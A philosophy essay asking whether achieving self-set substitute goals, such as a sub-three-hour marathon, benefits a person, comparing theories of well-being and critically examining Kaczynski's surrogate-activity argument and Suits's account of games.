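# Whether achieving substitute goals makes a life go better

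## What substitute goals are and how theories of well-being judge them

A substitute goal is one that a person adopts at least partly to have something to pursue, and that no need or earlier concern requires. People with enough to eat and a safe job set themselves many such goals, like completing a coin collection, solving the hardest crossword of the week, or learning to juggle five balls once four have become easy. Philosophers disagree about whether achieving these goals benefits the person who achieves them. This question belongs to the theory of well-being, which concerns how well a life goes for the person living it.

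Suppose a runner with a secure income decides to finish a marathon in under three hours, though nobody needs her to. She trains for four years and finishes in 2 hours, 59 minutes and 40 seconds. Running that fast takes considerable work. *Quantitative Analysis of 92 12-Week Sub-elite Marathon Training Plans* cites a study of 97 recreational runners in which those who finished in two and a half to three hours averaged 91.7 km a week.

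The three-hour mark in a marathon stands out only because of how people divide time, yet runners care about it. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014) examined more than nine million marathon finishing times and found 51.4% more runners in the minute just under three hours than in the minute just over. Boston Marathon qualifying times, pacesetters and the influence of other runners do not explain the bunching. Finishing times cannot show why runners adopted the target, and some surely wanted more than just something to pursue. But people evidently will push hard over the last two kilometres to reach a round number that brings them no outside reward.

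### Three senses of "substitute"

The runner wanted something to work at, and the goal of a three-hour marathon gave her that. Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician turned bomber, had such cases in mind when he wrote of "surrogate activity", meaning activity aimed at an artificial goal merely for the fulfilment of pursuing it.

People also call a goal a substitute when it replaces one they can no longer achieve. Allen and colleagues found that marathon runners who are falling behind their target time may switch mid-race to a slower round number. This kind of replacement raises a puzzle, which Heathwood (2014) mentions in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* as an objection to that theory. Someone who cannot get what he really wants may train himself to want what he can get. If he succeeds, he has everything he wants, but his situation still looks unfortunate in a way the runner's does not.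 The two senses of "substitute" can overlap, as when a pianist with a ruined hand takes up chess partly to replace the piano and partly to fill the evenings.

Sometimes a measure displaces the aim it stood for. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, who work on management accounting, named this surrogation. Their typical case is a manager who has to raise customer satisfaction and comes to treat the survey score as if it were customer satisfaction. They suggest that people replace an attribute that is hard to assess with one that is easier to assess, without noticing. Tying pay to the measure strengthens the tendency, but managers show it without such pay, and in later experiments seeing that someone was measuring was enough to produce it. A manager in this position is mistaken about what he is after, unlike the runner, who never took the clock to stand for anything else. Her case would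 become surrogation if she had started running for her health and then ran on a stress fracture to protect her time.

In work on bargaining between AI systems, "surrogate goal" has a different meaning: a decoy. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an agent an extra goal, such as preventing money from being burned, so that anyone who threatens the agent can target that goal instead of what its owner cares about.

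### Where the value might lie

Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, distinguishes the object of a goal, the process of reaching it, and the achievement itself. If we count pleasure separately, the runner's case has four possible sources of value.

Her pleasure includes the elation at the finish, the satisfaction of the following months and whatever she enjoyed in training. The sore legs and winter mornings count against it. The activity is the four years of running and planning. Portmore assesses it by asking what the process would have contributed if it had not ended in success.

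The object is the state of affairs the runner aims at, which is being across the line within three hours of the start. Portmore measures its value by the windfall, meaning what the object would have contributed if it had come about without her doing. He imagines someone who founds a company to get rich, goes bankrupt, and then inherits millions from an uncle. The money is as useful as if he had earned it, though he has achieved nothing. By contrast, if a taxi took the runner over the line in well under three hours, she would be no better off. Many substitute goals are like this, unlike a doctor's goal of curing a patient, whose recovery is worth having however it comes about.

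A person achieves a goal when she brings about its object through her own effort. According to Portmore, something is a goal only if the person intends to bring it about, so wanting to be rich without intending to do anything about it is a mere desire. The person's effort must also produce the result. If a runner trains for years but gets a fast time only because the organisers laid out a short course, she has not achieved what she set out to do.

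Long training has side benefits too. *Retrospective Analysis of Training and Its Response in Marathon Finishers Based* lists the respect of peers, weight loss and relief from anxiety among people's reasons for running marathons, along with achieving the goal itself. These benefits depend little, if at all, on finishing in under three hours.

To isolate achievement, suppose the runner has a training partner who did every session with her over the same four years and is just as fit, but finished in 3:00:20. If the partner knows her time, she is disappointed, so the two differ in pleasure as well as in success. Now suppose that her clock ran a minute slow. She reads 2:59:20, celebrates, is congratulated, and never learns of the error. The two are now equal in pleasure, activity and side benefits. If the runner's life has still gone even slightly better than her partner's, the reason must be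 that she actually achieved the goal they shared.

### What the theories imply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is non-instrumentally good for a person. Theories of well-being are about what is good for people in its own right, rather than things like money and medicine, which are good for them as means.

**Hedonism** is the theory that well-being consists in pleasure minus pain. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker describes an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years investigating a child's disappearance and dies wrongly believing that she has solved the case. Hedonists hold that her failure did not reduce her well-being, because she never felt it. They must also say that the mistimed partner has lost nothing.

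Hedonists can still recommend substitute goals. Pleasure is hard to get by aiming at it, and a person who keeps checking whether she is having a good time will not become absorbed in a game or a long run. So a hedonist may advise a marathon runner to care about finishing within three hours as though it mattered in itself. Whether this is good advice depends on how often people succeed and how they take failure, and some of the evidence is discouraging. Allen and colleagues cite one study of marathon runners in which only 26% reached the goal they had reported, and another in which satisfaction jumped at the goal and fell more steeply below it than it rose above it. For a hedonist, then, a demanding target is somewhat risky, and the enjoyment of training has to help make up for possible disappointment.

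**Desire-satisfaction theory** holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. In the standard version, a desire is satisfied when the desired state of affairs comes about, whether or not the person feels anything or knows about it. The runner very much wanted to break three hours and did, so she gained, and most desire theorists would say that the stronger her desire was, the more she gained. Her mistimed partner did not get what she wanted. Some desire theorists, including Heathwood, consider counting only satisfactions the person is aware of, but the partner still gains nothing from the race because she had no satisfied desire to be aware of.

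Substitute goals raise two difficulties for this theory. The first is that most of its defenders count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. Heathwood gives the example of a skier who wants snow in the mountains solely for the sake of her trip. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. The runner adopted her target in order to have something to work at. If she still wants the time only for that reason, her desire looks like the skier's desire for snow, and satisfying it adds nothing to her well-being. If she has come to want the time for its own sake, her desire counts. A desire theorist therefore has to know whether her motive changed over the four years.

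The other difficulty is that a person could apparently raise her well-being by creating desires and then satisfying them. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher, imagined being offered an unlimited free supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates an intense craving for itself every morning. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, the addict is better off, yet hardly anyone would accept the offer. Heathwood suggests counting only desires whose objects truly appeal to the person, which would exclude the addict's desire because she is merely driven to take the drug. This restriction still counts the runner's desire, but it helps less with someone who sets herself fifty trivial targets a day and finds every one of them delightful.

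Trifling goals are also a problem for theorists who ask what a person would want if she were fully informed. John Rawls described a gifted person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a bedrock disagreement, in which some readers will accept that this is the best life for her if she is informed and free of neurosis. Hooker thinks that satisfying such a desire would not in itself benefit anyone, though the pleasure might. A finishing time is no more useful than a count of grass blades, so anyone who agrees with Hooker about the grass but still thinks the runner has gained something needs to point to a difference between the two, such as the much greater difficulty of her running.

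**Objective-list theory** holds that several things are good for a person, at least some of them whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Hooker's list contains pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, he considers extended and difficult achievements more significant than narrow and easy ones, so running a marathon in under three hours after four years of training plausibly counts as a significant achievement.

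To test whether something belongs on the list, Hooker imagines two lives as alike as possible except that one contains more of it, and asks which is better for the person. He judges that the life with more significant achievement is better. A critic could answer that such a life must also contain more pleasure or friendship, and that these are what make it better. Hooker grants that it often does contain more of them, but replies that people sometimes sacrifice both for an achievement, and that some achievers never learn of their success. This shows that a life with more achievement need not contain more pleasure or friendship. His conclusion still rests on a judgement about the two lives that a hedonist will not share, though the hedonist's own view rests on reflective judgement just as much.

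Hooker's test leaves open whether "achievement" means doing something difficult or reaching one's own goal, and the value of one does not guarantee the value of the other. In the marathon example, running 3:00:20 is almost exactly as hard as running 2:59:40. If significance depends on difficulty and extent, the mistimed partner's achievement is nearly as significant as the other runner's, and she has lost almost nothing, although she failed at the one thing she set out to do. A desire theorist would consider her loss much greater.

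**Perfectionism** is the view that a good life consists in developing and exercising characteristic human capacities. Perfectionists often defend a list much like Hooker's, but they also explain why the items belong on it. Knowledge, for example, is good for people because acquiring it perfects their nature. Perfectionists will value the runner's endurance and her discipline over four years, but she had nearly all of this by the morning of the race, and her partner has it too. As Portmore points out, a perfectionist can value the process without valuing the success. To give weight to the last forty seconds, a perfectionist would have to add that completing a plan itself exercises a human capacity, beyond the skill and persistence that went into it.

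### Meaning and moral worth

A life can be good in ways other than being good for the person who leads it. Someone who ruins her health nursing others in an epidemic may have led a deeply meaningful life that was bad for her. Conversely, one might think that four years spent on a finishing time gave the runner's life little meaning and still hold that success was good for her. But the line between meaning and well-being is disputed. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, defends an account on which it is good for people to achieve goals they strongly and stably identify with, and on which a life well lived must be subjectively meaningful. On this account, it matters a great deal whether the three-hour marathon has become part of how the runner sees herself.

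Moral worth is also distinct from well-being. Even if a gift to charity is morally good, it may or may not be good for the giver. Aristotle thought that virtue benefits the virtuous person, but Hooker leaves living morally off his list. Perhaps the runner should have spent her training hours at a food bank. She could accept that criticism of how she used her time and still think that breaking three hours was good for her.

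### The question

Hedonists hold what Keller (2004) calls the Instrumental View, that achieving a goal is in a person's interest just in case the object of the goal would contribute to her welfare for independent reasons. Of Keller's two example goals, living happily passes this test and eating gravel does not. The runner's goal of finishing in under three hours also fails, since the time is worth nothing to her apart from her having run it. Portmore calls the opposing position the Achievement View, that achieving a goal can contribute to welfare apart from anything the object or the process contributes independently. Philosophers who think that only difficult goals count, or only rational ones, can also accept this view.

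The runner and her mistimed partner have done the same training and get the same pleasure and side benefits. The question is whether the runner's well-being gains anything more from her achieving a goal that she set herself in order to have something to pursue.

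## The critique of modern life as a pursuit of surrogate activities

Some critics of modern life would say that the runner got little from her success, because she spent four years pursuing a substitute for the goals people once had to reach. The best-known version of this criticism comes from Theodore Kaczynski, whose mail bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, written under the name FC (1995), he claimed that people who can easily meet their physical needs set up artificial goals, and that most of them find these goals less satisfying than real ones. The Washington Post printed the text in September 1995, after he threatened to send another bomb if no newspaper published it.

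Kaczynski wanted his readers to overthrow industrial society, but a person can accept everything he wrote about surrogate activities without wanting that. The fact that he was a murderer doesn't make his argument any better or worse. Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, adds that the ideas are already widely known, so it would be worse to leave them uncriticised.

### Where the ideas came from

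Readers have taken Kaczynski for a radical environmentalist, a green anarchist and a right-wing ecologist. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) checked these readings against his journals, notes and letters, including copies of papers the FBI took from his cabin, and concluded that none fits. According to Fleming, Kaczynski took his critique of technology mainly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and he took the ideas of the power process and surrogate activity from the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman.

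In UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021), Fleming lists five arguments in the manifesto. Ellul's influence is clearest in the claim that technology forms a self-perpetuating system outside human control. The runner's case depends on another of the five, that human beings are biologically and psychologically unsuited to life in a technological society. Someone could accept this second claim and still think that governments can control technology.

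Morris, in *The Human Zoo* (1969), compared city dwellers to zoo animals, which get their food without effort but still need something to do. He called the search for enough stimulation the Stimulus Struggle, and the pursuits that replace the work of staying alive "survival-substitute activities". Kaczynski's later term "surrogate activity" means nearly the same thing. In an earlier study of the archive, Fleming traced Kaczynski's power process to a combination of Morris's Stimulus Struggle and Seligman's work on learned helplessness.

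*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reviews experiments on the effects of uncontrollable events. In 1967, Overmier and Seligman found that dogs given inescapable electric shocks later failed to learn to escape shocks in a different situation, where escape was possible. Seligman and Maier then showed that the lack of control was responsible. Dogs that could end the first shocks by pressing a panel later learned to escape, while many dogs that had received the same shocks without any control did not. These experiments lend some support to Kaczynski's view that people who consistently fail become defeatist and depressed, but they do not show that people's efforts have to be aimed at food or shelter. A runner who trains and gets faster also controls the result, like the dogs with the panel.

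Writers unconnected with Kaczynski's bombings have made similar criticisms. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and religious writer, observed in his *Pensées* that huntsmen spend all day chasing a hare they would not take as a gift. He also wrote that a gambler would be unhappy if he were given each morning the money he might win that day, on condition that he not play, but would be bored if he played for nothing. The gambler has to play and to persuade himself that he wants the winnings. Kaczynski noticed something similar in European aristocrats, who put enormous energy into hunting though they did not need the meat. But Pascal thought that people keep themselves busy to avoid thinking about death and their own wretchedness, and that only God could cure them. If Pascal was right, hunting for food would also distract people without relieving their underlying wretchedness.

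Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher, distinguished true from false needs in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). False needs are those that powerful social interests implant in people, such as the need to relax and buy things in the way advertisements prescribe. Marcuse granted that people may greatly enjoy satisfying them. He also thought that individuals must decide for themselves which of their needs are true, but only once they are free enough to give their own answer. Kaczynski likewise complained that marketing makes people feel they need things their grandparents never dreamed of. But Marcuse hoped that machines would take over necessary work and leave people free to shape their lives, whereas Kaczynski wanted people to do that work again. Marcuse would also have objected less to the runner, since the wish to break three hours was probably not implanted by a company.

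### The argument

Kaczynski spread his argument over several parts of the manifesto. Put together, it has five premises:

1. People need goals that take effort, and they need to reach a reasonable share of them, for the most part under their own direction.
2. They meet this need by satisfying drives that take serious effort to satisfy.
3. Industrial society lets people satisfy their physical drives with very little effort, and puts some other drives beyond their power to satisfy.
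4. People fill the gap with artificial goals.
5. For many people, and perhaps most, artificial goals meet the need less well than real ones.

He concludes that most people in industrial society are not fully satisfied.

Kaczynski calls the need in the first premise the "power process" and thinks it probably has a biological basis. He asks us to imagine a man who can have anything he wants by wishing for it. The man has a lot of fun at first, then becomes bored and demoralised, and may end up clinically depressed. Kaczynski says history supports this, because leisured aristocracies tended to become decadent while those that had to fight to keep their power did not. He offers no evidence for this historical claim. The example of the wishing man is more persuasive, but it shows only that people need some goal that takes effort, and running a marathon could meet that need.

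Most people also need autonomy, which means directing their own efforts, either alone or in a small group. Half a dozen people satisfy this need when they discuss a goal and reach it together, but not when they work under rigid orders from above.

Kaczynski sorts human drives into those people can satisfy with minimal effort, those they can satisfy only with serious effort, and those they cannot satisfy at all. Hunter-gatherers need serious effort to feed themselves, while an employee in a rich country can do it by learning a modest skill, turning up on time and obeying instructions. But she has almost no influence over the safety of a nuclear power plant or the amount of pesticide in her food, so she cannot satisfy her drive for security. Love and status often still take serious effort, but he thinks this is not enough to fill most people's lives.

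Kaczynski claims that a job takes minimal effort, which anyone who has come home exhausted from a warehouse will doubt. He expects this objection and answers that in most low- and mid-level jobs the effort is merely that of obeying. Since warehouse workers clearly do exert themselves, his complaint about such work is mainly that it lacks autonomy.

The artificial goals in the fourth premise include surrogate activities and the wants that advertisers create, which take a lot of work to pay for. He counts science, athletics, art, humanitarian work, climbing the corporate ladder, golf, bodybuilding and stamp-collecting as surrogate activities. He admits that people pursue few of these merely to have something to work toward. A painter may need to express her feelings, for instance, and a scientist may want prestige. For most people, a job is a surrogate activity to the extent that they put in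 more effort than their pay and position require.

Kaczynski's main example is science. He argues that curiosity cannot be most scientists' chief motive, because only a chemist is curious about isopropyltrimethylmethane. If that chemist had lacked the money for graduate school and become an insurance broker, he would have cared about insurance and not at all about the compound. Kaczynski also rejects the desire to benefit humanity as the motive, since scientists in dangerous or useless fields are just as enthusiastic as those who develop vaccines. Edward Teller, for example, promoted nuclear power passionately but had also helped to develop the hydrogen bomb. Kaczynski concludes that scientists are mainly driven by the wish to have a problem, work on it and solve it.

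Kaczynski rules out curiosity and human welfare as motives for scientific work too quickly. A chemist's interest in a molecule is still curiosity, even if it took years of study to acquire and other people don't share it. Kaczynski also cites comparative linguistics as work with no conceivable relation to human welfare, but, as Moen points out, peculiarities of language in Kaczynski's own writings were crucial in connecting him to the manifesto.

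### Less satisfying, or worth less?

The fifth premise is a comparative psychological claim. If it is true of the runner, she would have got more satisfaction from reaching a goal she needed to reach, but she may still have got a lot from the marathon.

Kaczynski admits that many people say their surrogate activities fulfil them far more than the "mundane" business of meeting their physical needs. He replies that meeting those needs has become trivial, and that people now do it as small parts of an immense machine. On his view, then, the proper comparison is between running a marathon and getting food by one's own efforts, which few of his readers had ever done.

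Kaczynski also makes a claim about value. He writes in paragraph 86 that FC would still oppose industrial society even if most people in it were well satisfied, partly because it is "demeaning" to meet the need for the power process through surrogate activities. Surveys could in principle confirm or refute his psychological claim, but they could not settle this one, and he gives no argument for it. A hedonist would say that people fully satisfied by artificial goals are missing nothing that bears on their well-being. Even someone who agrees that such a life is demeaning might deny that it is bad for the person, since a courtier who demeans himself by flattering his way to a fortune may still do very well out of it.

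The most detailed support for the psychological claim is autobiographical. In *Reflections on Purposeful Work*, Kaczynski recalls that research in mathematics was varied and exciting, and that solving a hard problem gave him intense gratification. As he got older, though, he would prove a theorem and then ask himself what good it did him. He eventually grew bored with mathematics, and also with music, reading, television and collecting coins. In the woods of Montana he dragged poles to his cabin and cut them up for firewood. The work was monotonous and gave him no pleasure, but he felt he had done something worthwhile, solely because he needed the fuel and had little money. He says cutting firewood unnecessarily would bring no fulfilment. He also kept hunting snowshoe rabbits on the same steep slopes long after the excitement had gone, and believed he would have become bored with that too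 if going without the meat had not been a real hardship.

Many people who have heated a house with wood they cut themselves will recognise the feeling. But this testimony comes from one man, who had left his profession, colleagues and city all at once. He says that many of his statements are unproved, that he means them especially for men, and that the lack of autonomy mattered more to him than the lack of purpose. So we cannot tell how much of his satisfaction came from needing the firewood and how much from having no employer.

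In the essay, Kaczynski also explains why other people do not share his boredom. In what he calls a "closely organized" mind, a person's beliefs readily affect his feelings. If such a person gets an A by cheating on an exam, he feels no pride, because he knows that the grade does not reflect his ability. Likewise, he cannot feel that his work has a purpose once he sees that he adopted the purpose only to have something to do. People with loosely organized minds never make the connection and go on happily. Kaczynski compares young mathematicians, turning out papers for a handful of specialists, to a man who contentedly stacks blocks each day for a keeper to knock down.

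This explanation lets no researcher's experience count against the claim, because it treats dissatisfaction as confirmation and satisfaction as a failure to think clearly about the work. The analogy with cheating is also weak. The cheat's pride depends on a false belief about how well he did, but the runner has no false belief about her race. She knows that nobody needed her to finish in under three hours, and she did run that fast. Her pride would be at risk only if she also believed that goals are worthless unless someone needs them, which is the point in dispute.

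### Kaczynski's test

Paragraph 39 of the manifesto gives a rule of thumb for identifying surrogate activities. Suppose a person who devotes much time and energy to some goal had to spend most of his days staying alive, and that this work was varied, interesting and demanding for both body and mind. If he would not feel a serious loss at never reaching the goal, his pursuit of it is a surrogate activity.

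Kaczynski's example is Hirohito, the Japanese emperor, who devoted himself to marine biology and became distinguished in it. Kaczynski says that if Hirohito had had to work at interesting tasks to stay alive, he would not have felt deprived by not knowing the anatomy of marine animals. That seems likely, though Kaczynski gives no evidence about Hirohito himself.

The runner's pursuit also looks like a surrogate activity, since she would hardly have worried about a marathon time if she had spent those four years fishing, building and tracking game. But most people would feel deprived if they never had a loving relationship, however absorbing the rest of their lives, so Kaczynski does not count the pursuit of love as one.

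The test becomes more awkward when applied to campaigning for other people's rights. Kaczynski counts activism as a surrogate activity when the issue is not important to the activist personally, and gives the example of white people working for the rights of nonwhite minorities. Some of these activists might not miss the campaign if they had to spend their time getting food, but the people whose rights were at stake would still lack those rights. The test can therefore count a white campaigner's work as a surrogate activity but not a black campaigner's, even though both are working for the same law and would do the same good by passing it.

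A parent trying to save a sick child is not pursuing a surrogate activity, because no amount of interesting survival work would make up for the child's death. But the doctor treating the child might have been perfectly content as a hunter. If so, her work is a surrogate activity, even though she and the parent have the same goal and she may be the one who achieves it.

These verdicts make sense if the test measures how replaceable a goal is for the person pursuing it, meaning how easily she could have had another goal instead without feeling the loss. That is different from both the goal's worth and how much she benefits by reaching it. The doctor's patient is still cured even if the doctor would have been happy hunting instead. Replaceable things can also be good for us. The potatoes I ate tonight fed me, even though I would not have missed them if I had eaten rice.

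Some goals are hard to replace but worthless. Parfit's addict, whose drug gives him no pleasure, would feel seriously deprived without it even if he spent his days tracking deer for food. By Kaczynski's rule, getting the drug is therefore not a surrogate activity. Kaczynski could reply that the rule is only a rough way to identify artificial goals, not to rank them. But then the rule doesn't support his claim that artificial goals are worth less.

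It is also unclear which person the test asks us to imagine. We might take the runner as she is, two weeks before the race, and move her to a forest, where she would probably be very upset. Or we might imagine that she had grown up in the forest and never heard of a marathon, in which case she would not miss it. Kaczynski's example of the chemist who becomes an insurance broker points to the second reading. But if we apply that reading to love, a man who had grown up elsewhere would never have met his wife and would not miss her, and a parent would never have had the child he loves. To get the right answer about the child, we have to imagine the parent with his present attachments. If we do the same for a devoted scientist or a runner in the last weeks of training, they may well pass the test too.

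Kaczynski could answer that people need *some* love and *some* children wherever they grow up, while nobody needs to run a marathon. But if needs are described that generally, it is harder to be sure that people can do without art and skill. In his essay on purposeful work, he reports that after living in the woods for some time and working hard for his food, he began to want to draw and carve the animals he hunted. He also accepts that hunter-gatherers have artistic and spiritual pursuits, and he thinks these pursuits gain from their connection with food. That may be true, but he evidently still wanted to do something that would not feed him, even though his survival work was hard and interesting.

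### Running the test in reverse

Kaczynski asks whether people occupied with the work of survival would miss their artificial goals. We can also ask the reverse. Suppose a composer has her meals delivered and spends most of her time writing music, which uses her abilities in a varied and interesting way. Many composers in her position would not feel seriously deprived by not foraging for their own food. By the same reasoning, foraging would be a surrogate activity for someone who had no music to write.

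The composer still needs to eat. If the deliveries stopped, she would miss food far more than a hunter misses string quartets, and this is a real difference between needs and other goals. But Kaczynski has to show that she needs to *get* food by her own effort, which doesn't follow from her needing food. A composer who eats well without foraging is a counterexample unless she is missing something without realizing it.

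A related problem is that he chose the hardships of his life in Montana. He gave up an assistant professorship in mathematics at Berkeley for a life in which he had to cut wood to keep warm. Once he was in Montana in winter, he needed the firewood, so cutting it was not artificial in his sense. As a teenager he had daydreamed about living as a hunter-gatherer and building systems of primitive bridges to give himself a long-term purpose. As an adult he thought such artificial purposes silly. Yet a person who gives up an easy income and then finds fulfilment in the resulting hardship has arranged to have needs, much as the players of a game accept obstacles in order to overcome them.

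This need not make his satisfaction any less real. But it suggests that people who choose a situation in which they have to work may find the same fulfilment as people who had no choice. If so, the distinction between real and artificial goals cannot depend on whether someone set the situation up.

### Restlessness

Kaczynski's main public evidence that artificial goals satisfy people less than real ones is that those who pursue them are "never satisfied, never at rest". His examples are the money-maker who keeps striving for more wealth, the scientist who solves one problem and moves on to another, and the long-distance runner who drives himself to go farther and faster.

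Kaczynski takes the restlessness of people who pursue surrogate activities as a sign that these activities do not satisfy them. But hunger also returns, and we do not conclude that eating fails to satisfy it. A hunter who eats his fill has to go out again in a day or two, and Kaczynski himself hunted rabbits on the same slopes year after year. He might reply that a hunter needs the same amount of meat each week, whereas a marathon runner who finishes in 2:59 then wants to run 2:55. This reply has some force, especially when the goal is money. But targets can also rise because people get better at things and enjoy a task more when it still stretches them. Many surrogate activities do not escalate at all, such as the crossword that some people do every morning for forty years without wishing it were harder.

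Kaczynski's own first premise also gives us reason to expect this restlessness. If people need goals and effort, then reaching any goal leaves them in need of another, whether the goal was to catch a deer or set a personal best. The fighting aristocrats in his example stayed healthy because they could never stop fighting. Pascal was more consistent about this, writing that people struggle against obstacles to win rest and find rest unbearable once they have it.

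To use restlessness as evidence, then, Kaczynski must show that people with real goals stop being restless once they achieve them. He writes that in primitive societies a young man becomes a hunter, moves on without reluctance to raising a family, and is then ready to accept old age and death. Modern people, he claims, put off having children and worry about keeping their looks and strength because they have never put their bodies to practical use. This is the right sort of comparison, but he supports it with no observations of actual people, and there are simpler explanations for the difference, such as modern access to contraception and dentists. We would need data from small-scale societies to know whether people there are more satisfied.

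### Motives that outgrow their origins

Kaczynski often infers what a goal is now from how it began. In *Reflections on Purposeful Work*, he describes a scientist who decides to benefit humanity because he needs purposeful work. Kaczynski argues that, since humans have no instinct to help masses of unknown strangers, the scientist's real purpose is simply to meet his need for purposeful work, and that he set up the goal of "benefiting humanity" to make his work feel purposeful.

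In 1937, the American psychologist Gordon Allport gave reasons to distrust this kind of inference. He argued that adult motives can become "functionally autonomous", meaning that they continue after the motives they grew from have disappeared. A man goes to sea to earn a living and comes to love it. Years later he is a rich banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he longs for the sea more than ever. A craftsman first works carefully because his income depends on it, and continues to do so when it no longer does. For Allport, the connection between the early motive and the present one is historical, so we cannot learn what the banker wants now from why he first went to sea.

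The same may happen to someone who takes up running to have something to do. After four years, she may want to run a marathon in under three hours whether or not it gives her something to do, and would not want to trade this goal for an equally absorbing hobby. The scientist may have chosen malaria research from a list of possible careers and now be distressed by the number of deaths. In both cases the goal began as a substitute, but the person no longer pursues it merely to have a goal.

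Allport's examples show that people can come to want for its own sake something they first pursued for another reason, but not how often this happens. In Kaczynski's own career in mathematics, by contrast, the early excitement wore off and nothing replaced it. He could therefore accept Allport's point and apply his own test to a person's present motives, asking whether she would now feel deprived without her goal. This would be a better test, but he could no longer classify science, sport and humanitarian work as largely surrogate activities without asking the people who do them, and his criticism would no longer apply to those who had grown most attached to their goals.

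### Moen's objections

Moen objects that Kaczynski, in arguing against technology as a whole, considers only its harms. Since the late eighteenth century, average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled worldwide, and fertilisers, sewers, antibiotics and vaccines helped to bring this about. Moen also mentions reading glasses, painkillers and pianos among the benefits. He suspects that Kaczynski gave such things little or no value, though Kaczynski may have left them out because everyone knows about them.

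Moen's most important objection is that Kaczynski treats harms from nature and harms from technology unequally. Kaczynski concedes that primitive people were powerless against disease, but says that they could accept the risk stoically. Moen asks why people in industrial societies cannot accept their own troubles in the same way. The only explanation he finds in the manifesto is that disease is part of the nature of things and no one's fault, while modern dangers are imposed on us by other people. That difference matters for assigning blame, but Kaczynski is comparing how well people live, and a child who dies of smallpox has not lived better than one who dies of pollution.

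Moen finds this unequal treatment throughout Kaczynski's critique. Kaczynski worries that power plants may fail but not that the rains may, about bureaucracies but not oppressive tribes, and more about tedious office work than about tedious work before industry. He even denies that the opportunities society gives people have value, because he thinks whoever accepts them is still on a leash. Moen writes that industrial society "simply cannot win" by Kaczynski's standards.

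The distinction between real and artificial goals has the same weakness. The hunter has his goal because he gets hungry, while the runner chooses hers, but this difference doesn't explain why it would be better for a person to achieve a goal that nature forces on him. Kaczynski never says what makes a life good. Moen suggests that Kaczynski could be a perfectionist, or could believe in the ultimate value of naturalness, struggle, freedom or fulfilment, or several of these. If struggle is what has value, the runner had four years of it. If naturalness has value, she had less of it than the hunter, but Kaczynski would then need to explain why naturalness is good for a person.

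Some of the unequal treatment may rest on a claim about feelings. People often mind a harm more when someone else inflicted it, and Kaczynski writes that modern people feel humiliated and angry at threats they cannot influence. He also distinguishes being safe from feeling secure, which he thinks comes from confidence in one's ability to look after oneself. A hunter facing a fierce animal can at least fight. Read this way, the unequal treatment is less arbitrary than Moen makes it seem, but the claim about feelings still gives no reason to ignore the child's death from smallpox.

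### The reply from autonomy

Kaczynski's best reply to Moen is to make autonomy central to his argument. In the manifesto he defines freedom as control, alone or in a small group, over the life-and-death matters of one's existence: food, clothing, shelter and defence. He adds that a person is not free if anyone else has power over him, however kindly and permissively they use it. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit later defended a similar idea, that someone is unfree if another person can interfere with him at will, even if that person never does. On such a view, a drought and an employer can both leave a man hungry, but they differ in principle because only the employer is a person with power over him.

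This reply also explains why Kaczynski thought hobbies were inadequate compensation. He observed that modern society lets us do anything we like as long as it is unimportant. The runner may choose her race, her target and her shoes, but she has little say over the price of her food or whether she keeps her job. When she organises her life around a finishing time, she exercises control over something on which little depends. He feared a future in which, as Moen quotes him, everyone has "a wholesome hobby to keep him busy" and human beings are perhaps happy but have become domestic animals.

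One can take Kaczynski's concern seriously without accepting his remedy. A hunter who depends on his band can have masters too, and Kaczynski himself mentions the abuse of women among Aboriginal Australians. Pettit thought that good laws could protect people from one another's power, which is far more promising than destroying factories. Controlling one's own food supply also doesn't make up for losing control over infection.

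More importantly, the complaint is no longer about the runner's goal. Kaczynski grants that people generally have a great deal of autonomy in their surrogate activities, and the runner has far more control over her training than over her work. Her problem, if she has one, is with her job. If she owned a farm, depended on nobody and ran marathons on the side, the argument from autonomy would give no reason to think less of her running.

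Similarly, suppose a man serving a long prison sentence teaches himself chess and, after ten years, beats a master by post. A warden who cited the victory as proof that the prisoner lacked nothing would insult him by treating chess as a replacement for his freedom. But we can consistently think that he ought to be free and that winning the game was good for him.

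## Goals taken up for the sake of pursuing them

The prisoner who learned chess spent ten years trying to achieve checkmate, an outcome nobody needs. All chess players take up this goal so that they can play, and hardly anyone thinks worse of chess for that. If people can benefit from pursuing such a goal, choosing a goal in order to have something to pursue can't in itself be a mistake.

### What makes something a game

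In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines a game as an activity with a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game, and rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. The players accept these rules because the rules make the activity possible. Suits summarises playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

*Games and the Good Life* (Ridge, 2021) illustrates the definition with golf. The golfer's goal is for the ball to be in the cup. She could walk over and drop it in, but a rule makes her hit it with a club. In most of life it would be foolish to turn down the easier way, but without that rule there would be no golf. Golfers don't wish they could use their hands, and a mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride (New Statesman, 2019).

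The Marginalian (2026) quotes a passage in which Suits distinguishes the goal of winning from the goal of taking part, and says that the goal of taking part is not strictly part of the game. A golfer may play because she wants something to do on a Sunday, but on the green she is still sincerely trying to sink the putt.

By this definition the runner is playing a game too. Her goal is to cross the finish line before the clock shows three hours, and a taxi would get her there in time. The rules require her to cover the course on foot, and she accepts them because she wants to run the distance. She would turn down the taxi even if nobody could find out. For the organisers, the winner is whoever finishes first, so she has added her own way of winning. She may also hope to lose weight or impress her colleagues. Ridge points out that, for Suits, the wish to play must be among a player's reasons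 but needn't be the only one, which is why a salaried footballer can still play football.

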